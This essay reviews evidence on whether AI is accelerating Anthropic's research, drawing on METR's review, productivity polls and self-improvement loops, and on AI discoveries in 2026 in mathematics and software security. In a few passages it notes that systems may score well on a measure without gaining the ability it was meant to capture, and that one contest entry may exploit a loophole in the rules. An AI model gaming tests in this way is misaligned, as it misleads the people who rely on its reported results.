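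### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because making employees faster doesn't make the company faster by the same amount.

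Suppose AI can help with half of the time a research project takes, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the first half 12 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.85 times faster. Employees could then be right about the speedup on their own tasks while the company moved at roughly the pace METR found. But they could also be wrong about that speedup, and the polls don't show which is true.

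In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of such surveys, objecting to the sample size, the wording of the questions and Anthropic's interpretation of the answers. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent on it.

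Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can also mislead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

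METR's Thomas Kwa put the eightfold increase in lines of code into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher achieves (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

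### Redactions and independence

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

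Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat quotes him as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a plausible reason to withhold a training method, but a weaker one for withholding a summary of how much each cause contributed. METR does say that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing secrets.

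Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic of the intelligence explosion who said that the report "is missing too much". Mowshowitz instead read METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. Neither reading gives an outsider much reason to change their estimate. METR said it found the redacted evidence informative, which shows that the evidence affected its view, but not how well the evidence would withstand criticism.

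Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Under a separate, later arrangement, six METR employees work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic also still chooses its evaluators.

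The objection to the index is harder to answer. Anthropic designed it and supplied the scores for models that nobody else can test. METR saw sample tasks and answers, so it did not have to accept a bare number, but it names several ways in which the index could mislead:

- It concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere.
- Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was really 25% higher, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.
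- The index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world, so it could also understate the acceleration.

### What Anthropic has said about its pace

Anthropic has a reason to measure the speed-up because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it plans to take as its models become more capable, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI doing that research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

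According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration and called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold.

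Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained twofold acceleration, although it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That estimate is compatible with METR's 1.9, and METR's interval also starts at 1.5. Neither figure reaches 2, and METR had newer models to work with.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The amended prospectus and the system card can both be correct, because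 the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

The declaration is therefore partly a forecast and adds little independent support to METR's measurement. McCandlish has promised a fuller report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### How much AI does without people

METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. According to KSL, METR understood that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

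In its own index of automation, Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work also doesn't measure how important that work is. If a system takes over the most routine quarter of a laboratory's tasks, the laboratory may still depend on people for every decision that determines whether the next model is any good.

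According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise from 1% to 26% is real, but it is weak evidence about the last tasks, which may be much harder to automate than the first.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Systems that need this much help can still be useful, but a self-improvement loop that relied on them alone would keep stopping.

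Kirgis and colleagues tested the harder part of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The experiment is small, the original authors may have held work on their own questions to a high standard, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic and supports Salvaggio's suspicion that skill at coding doesn't automatically bring the other skills research needs.

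Dario Amodei gave a similar description at the end of November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that today's AI cannot build its own successor without human involvement but may be able to soon.

### Whether AI research is like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to close this gap and reach superintelligence by 2030. He agrees with skeptics that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. It has matched or passed them in a few fields, such as mathematics, that offer many automatic ways to check whether an answer is right or a change is an improvement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research is another such field. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs, and would then help to build systems that are good at those jobs.

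Patel's main example is pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers can measure how well the model predicts passages it has never seen, and a lower error is an improvement by definition. He also suggests broader tests, such as measuring how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or training one only on texts from before 1700 to see whether it can work out general relativity.

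One reader, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day, since Jim did and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel replied that poor performance in ordinary jobs is compatible with his argument. He said that GPT-6 can't edit his videos but does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, and that if AI researchers could fit that much progress into one year, AI would soon be able to do ordinary jobs too. This answers Jim's objection, since slow progress in most offices doesn't show that progress in AI laboratories is slow. It also means Patel can't use most workers' experience as evidence for his argument.

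Cindy Wu argues that someone has to define a measure before a system can improve on it, and that a system may learn to score well without gaining the ability the measure was supposed to capture. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into measures that are hard to game. Patel answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on translation but also proved good at generating text and images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many other fields.

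These examples show that some advances spread, but Patel chose them because they spread. Researchers have also tried many ideas that helped on only one benchmark, and those are easy to forget. A fairer test would count how many of all the changes that improved one measure also improved the others.

Wu also objected that progress depends on data, which AI research can't produce by itself. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. This seems to support Wu, but Patel points out that the data improved mostly because people found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in any other subject. His reply works for pre-training on text, but less well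 for skills such as running a laboratory, about which people have written relatively little.

The comparison with mathematics has another weakness, which none of these replies resolves. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a valid proof stays valid. Testing a new training method can require training a model, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. AI research therefore has many scores, but fewer that are reliable and take little computation to obtain, so automated researchers would still have to choose which experiments to run with the computing power available. METR's finding fits Patel's view because the speed-up appeared on the kind of task where he would expect it, but it doesn't test his further claim that other abilities will follow.

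### One speed-up or a loop that feeds itself

If AI helps a laboratory work twice as fast, the laboratory may stay at that speed, slow down again or keep accelerating. The table shows three simple cases, with progress measured in years at the old pace.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extra speed halves every year | 2 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| The pace doubles once and stays there | 2 | 4 | 6 |
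| The pace doubles again every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

All three give the same result after one year, and METR has only about a year of observations since the pace changed. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, believes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. Crossing Anthropic's threshold would not settle that either, because a single lasting doubling caused by AI would satisfy both of the threshold's conditions.

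A self-reinforcing loop should make scores rise faster and faster. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as suddenly rising about twice as steeply from around October 2025, which looks more like a single change of pace than a gradual build-up. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had increased further in recent months. METR's figure of 1.9, which includes the newest models, is also higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published without them, which is consistent with the most recent growth being the fastest. But the difference of 0.2 is small compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

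Each new model should also speed up research more than the last one did, even if staff and computing power stop growing. Anthropic's staff report larger gains with newer models, but these reports come from the polls that METR considers very weak evidence. Nobody has tested the prediction by holding staff and computing power constant. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, even a self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself could produce a speed-up as large as the one METR found.

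The time between generations would also be informative. Anthropic finished training three successive models within about three months, but a company can train several models in overlapping runs. The dates would show a fast self-improvement loop only if Model 2 had helped to create Model 3, and Model 3 had helped to create Model 4. The public evidence doesn't show whether they did.

An economic loop in which AI revenue pays for chips can also appear to accelerate because the fastest-growing company has become a larger share of the total. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth moved toward tenfold as Anthropic's share rose.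 Neither company needed to grow faster for this to happen. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it makes up most of the total.

The evidence so far favors a real speed-up, mostly due to AI, but it covers too short a period and is too uncertain to show that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This removes one reason to expect the acceleration to fade soon, but METR is not confident in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

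The next year of data will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has begun to deliberately slow the process by which its models help build their successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. The company also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for its first 14 days, except for safety research, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic's index rises more slowly in 2027, researchers will have to separate the effect of these delays from that of research getting harder.

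## Finding what people have not considered

Anthropic's speed-up appeared on tasks with results that someone can check. Most of the AI discoveries of 2026 also come from such tasks, including security holes in widely used software and proofs of famous conjectures. Whether discoveries in other fields will follow depends partly on why people had missed these. Perhaps nobody had the right idea, or perhaps people could have found the answers but never spent the months needed.

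### Kinds of novelty

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combination joins familiar ideas that nobody had put together before, as when Charles Babbage borrowed the punched cards of weaving looms for a calculating machine. Exploration finds something new within an established way of thinking, such as a legal chess opening that nobody had tried. Transformation changes the way of thinking itself, so ideas that made no sense before become possible. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and arrived at geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

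Boden's three kinds of creativity describe how a result differs from earlier ideas, but not why nobody had found it. Often the reason is only that nobody made the effort. For example, a good programmer could have found a certain bug by reading 50,000 lines of old code, but nobody paid anyone to read them. Such neglected solutions are a fourth case, which can overlap with combination and exploration. A machine can find them without being cleverer than a good programmer, if it works cheaply and for long enough.

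The best known example of machine novelty comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators. The part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games put the chance of a person playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. (In the fourth game Lee found a move that AlphaGo had thought equally unlikely, and won.)

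Move 37 was exploration if the space is the set of legal Go games. But it also broke a principle that professionals learn about which moves deserve attention, so for players who then revised their principles, it came closer to transformation. People had studied Go intensively for centuries, so the move was hardly a neglected solution. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before.

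### Search with a verifier

AlphaGo could play a move that no expert would have suggested because it could estimate, without asking an expert, whether the move improved its chances. A verifier is a cheap and reliable test of whether a proposed solution is right. With a verifier, a system can propose something, test it, keep the best results and vary them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company introduced in May 2025, does this with computer programs:

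1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version.
2. A language model receives a few earlier versions with their scores and proposes a change.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and measures how well it does.
4. The system stores the good versions, along with some that are merely different, and draws on them for the next round.

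The versions that are different but not better are useful because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck, like a hiker in fog who always walks uphill and ends up on a small hill rather than the highest one.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers when the entries are complex. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's result was exploration, since people had been looking for such shortcuts for half a century and a computer can check any candidate.

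The new method was also a small improvement. For very large matrices, mathematicians measure efficiency by an exponent, where lower is better. Strassen's method gives log₂ 7, or about 2.807, and repeated use of the new method gives log₄ 48, or about 2.793. By 2024 mathematicians had already proved an exponent of 2.371 by other means, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) finds no AI contribution to that record. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

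The method works well in mathematics, code and games because tests there are fast, take few resources and give clear results. If a test takes one second, 1,000 computers can run more than 30 billion of them a year. A laboratory with ten benches and week-long experiments can run about 500. A system that learns from drug trials may wait five years for one round of feedback.

When a test is ambiguous, most of the proposals that pass it can be bad. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 works, and the test passes every good proposal but also 1% of the bad ones. Of 10,000 proposals, about 101 will pass, and only one of those will work. More searching doesn't help, because a system that keeps the highest-scoring proposals also keeps those that exploit flaws in the test. METR mentions a possible case from a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Someone has claimed a time of 1.828 seconds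 with an AI system's help, but the organizers have not acknowledged it, and there are doubts about whether the entry exploits a loophole in the rules.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and AI companies have used them to show what their models can do. This went badly at first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, which is useful but isn't a new discovery.

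Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test. Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered both important and difficult from the 652 still open on his site in August 2026. Each AI system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. It had to write its solution in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

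OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
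| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,400, out of more than $220,000 spent on all the attempts. The rest went on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that were never solved. Luck doesn't seem to explain the successes, because Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried, and a few more attempts made no difference on most of the others.

The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about points at equal distances. The written proof was 18 pages long, and Epoch reports that the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used.

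By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A stronger OpenAI model produced many of those solutions at once. The better model seems to have succeeded where repeated attempts with Astra had failed, although it wasn't limited to Epoch's budget.

It is hard to say what kind of novelty these solutions have until mathematicians have studied them. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that combined existing ideas in a new way, drawing on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems.

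### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The stronger model had already produced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, meaning that its speed in the equations rises to infinity in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the institute chose in 2000. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the model had found such a breakdown, in which a vortex spirals inward, growing longer and thinner, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

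OpenAI's researchers shaped the search. After hearing a rumor on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, or internal friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed the most useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at $6–10 million, several times the prize.

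People were already close to solving this problem. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next of the seven to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working towards a solution with AI tools, and the rumor turned out to be about them. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on the version with an outside force after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before the pair published it. Either way, OpenAI's agents seem to have explored an area that experts already considered promising, and a solution might have come soon without them.

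On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 sets of results. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

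The release doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 sets by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because one set can cover several problems and some results are only partial. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the other problems were, either. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Because they took so little computing power, many of these results may be neglected solutions that a specialist could have found with enough time, although mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for decades.

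Larger claims followed. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is part of another prize problem. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and he and Buckmaster claimed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. The table shows how far outsiders had checked each claim, according to the latest reports in early December 2026.

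| Claim | Computer check | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof passes | Clay says it is "apparently" settled, and its review continues |
| The 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results have Lean proofs | Three withdrawn, at least 14 revised |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Lean proof passes | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accept it, but critics say it doesn't answer the prize question |
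| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof passes | Two Lean organizations certify both statement and proof, but nobody has read it all |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete, because a data file is missing | Not yet possible in full |

A proof that passes in Lean is almost certainly valid, but it proves only the exact statement at the top of the file, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, and the organization that develops Lean have confirmed the match for the Riemann hypothesis. The physicist Peter Woit disputes the match for Yang–Mills. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem explicitly excludes the weak form of existence in the Lean statement unless the solver also establishes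 further properties.

The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that this had happened with Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Mathematicians can therefore know that a result is true without knowing which argument proves it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" in its present form, though he thinks it could after serious rewriting.

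### Discovery outside pure mathematics

It is unclear who made one of the main discoveries claimed in biology in 2026. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had credited Claude with helping to discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the important idea may have been the group's, and Claude may have recombined or extended what it was given. Nobody can classify the result until it is clear what Claude received. A proof is equally valid wherever its ideas come from, but predicting what an AI system will find next requires knowing which ideas were its own.

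Single cases are also easy to cherry-pick. METR instead gathered public records of discoveries in several fields and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026. The sharpest rise is in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into a system. In the table below, cURL is a program for transferring data over the internet and OpenSSL is a library that encrypts it. The fourth column assumes each count continues at the same rate for the rest of the year.

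| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8× | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11× | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8× | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5× | 1.3% |

Most of these are probably neglected solutions, since the code was available and experts knew the common types of flaw. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the company's Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning, according to the company's announcement.

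These counts are hard to interpret, however. The small shares credited to AI at Firefox and Microsoft may mean that finders don't mention using it, or that people have searched harder by ordinary means because they fear what AI will find. Severe flaws have also increased less than minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, found that new vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number attackers are known to have used rose by 10%. Attackers often start using a flaw months after it becomes public, so that gap could still close.

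METR found that progress in mathematics has probably accelerated, though the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had helped to solve three problems from five established lists of open problems in 2026. The longer list of Erdős problems shows a clearer rise in solutions, but many of the solution dates are unreliable. METR compiled this evidence in August, before the Navier–Stokes result and the 722 manuscripts. Even if a sizable fraction of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the acceleration in mathematics is now much harder to doubt.

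METR also looked at seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, and none showed a clear change of pace. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 through better software alone. People competing to train a small language model as fast as possible have cut the training time about 700-fold since 2019, and the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the speedup.

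METR calls this something of a puzzle. It matters because these efforts have excellent verifiers. Anyone can time a program or let two chess engines play 20,000 games. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. A good verifier is evidently not enough to speed up discovery in a whole field.

METR suggests several explanations for the difference. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, or language models may be better suited to that task. AI companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, and some of the records may be poor. Another explanation could be neglect. Stockfish's developers have tested small changes for more than a decade and have presumably left few easy gains, while old code is full of flaws that nobody has looked for. If neglect explains much of the difference,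 AI should make discoveries most often where few skilled people have worked, even if the problems there are no easier.

METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations. AI agents collected the records and did the analysis, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain despite its checks. The records also cover only fields where someone can count results. Most physicists, chemists and biologists judge one another's work on its merits, and no count would show whether that work has become faster or better.

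### Research ideas before and after testing

In two experiments, people judged machine ideas without a verifier. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research proposal each. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and the team edited all the proposals into one style so that reviewers couldn't tell which ones the AI wrote. Expert reviewers rated the AI proposals 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ones 4.8.

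The AI system also repeated itself. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on a topic were distinct, so asking it for more ideas soon stopped producing new ones.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea or a human one. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures, though 43 projects are too few to establish a human advantage.

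The AI proposals had apparently sounded better than they were. Unfamiliar combinations are easy to produce and look novel on paper, but most don't work. The human experts probably discarded many ideas because they foresaw problems.

These experiments used models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues added a verifier, an automatic system that carried out the AI's ideas, measured the results and fed them back, much as AlphaEvolve does. After ten rounds, the search had cut the time to train a small language model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. On a second task, teaching a model to reason, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. But the search often stopped improving early. When the team instead trained the model on the results, its average idea got better but its best idea did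 not, because it settled on simple, safe proposals.

The models could therefore find better methods when they could learn from experiments which ideas worked. That doesn't show that they had become better at judging ideas in advance. In the more recent test by Kirgis and colleagues, authors rejected the papers that AI agents had written on their questions, which suggests that judgment remained a weakness in mid-2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison with the newest models.

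### Insight or persistence

Many of the 2026 results seem to have come from persistence. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's program except that it was very complicated. He says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". By his account, the AI supplied labor, and the proof counts as a neglected solution.

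Sometimes a discovery takes little work. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. After OpenAI announced that Astra had constructed a type of group that mathematicians had sought for years, people used an ordinary chat window to get two older models to prove that such groups exist. But these people already knew that the problem was solvable and which answer to aim for. That information would be very valuable to a mathematician who has to choose among hundreds of problems, any of which might be false or hopeless.

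Persistence alone can't explain the results, because blind search can be relied on to find only very short proofs. Suppose a proof is a sequence of steps, and a system can examine 10¹⁸ sequences. The table shows the longest proof it is sure to find for different numbers of possible continuations at each step.

| Continuations considered per step | Longest proof found | With 1,000 times more effort |
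|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 steps | 21 steps |
| 1.5 | 102 steps | 119 steps |
| 1.2 | 227 steps | 265 steps |

Real proofs have more structure than this, and partial results can guide a search. But the table shows why judging which steps are promising can help more than added effort. Reducing the average number of continuations from 1.5 to 1.2 more than doubles the length of proof within reach, while a thousandfold increase in effort adds only 17 steps. A system that solves hard problems by search must therefore have considerable judgment, even if some people would not call it insight.

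In Epoch's repeated attempts, Astra solved the same two problems ten times out of ten, so its successes were unlikely to be lucky guesses. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the general approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026). It supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand.

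None of these cases is a clear example of transformation. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he sees few of the new ideas the field will need in the Yang–Mills material. A system that passed Patel's suggested test, working out general relativity from texts written before 1700, would have changed the way of thinking. The results of 2026 mostly answer questions people had already asked. That may partly reflect what companies chose to try, since solving a famous open problem makes a better announcement than a new theory whose importance nobody can yet judge. New concepts could also be hidden in the Riemann proof, whose unreleased written version runs to more than 250,000 pages.

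For some purposes the difference between insight and persistence doesn't matter. A theorem is just as true if a machine proved it after a million failed attempts, and an attacker can use a security hole however the machine found it. Someone who wants to know whether AI will soon produce many more results of the same sort can count the successes and ignore how they came about.

The difference matters for predicting how long the discoveries will continue. If AI is mostly clearing a backlog of neglected problems, discoveries will come in a burst and then slow as the backlog shrinks, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If judgment improves with each model, later models will keep solving problems that today's models can't. OpenAI's stronger model solved Erdős problems that Astra had failed to solve, which favors the second view, but this is a single comparison with unequal budgets.

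The difference between persistence and judgment about what to try matters even more for predicting progress in other fields. Persistence helps only where a system can make many attempts. A laboratory that can run 500 experiments a year has little use for a system that needs a million attempts, but would gain a great deal from one that can tell which 500 are worth running. Si's experiments tested something close to this ability to choose, and the models of 2024 did poorly. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about medicine until someone shows that the newest models can pick good experiments before seeing the results.

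Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If researchers knew how hard those problems were and how much computing power OpenAI had spent on them, they could see whether more computing power leads to more solutions or whether that mainly takes a better model.

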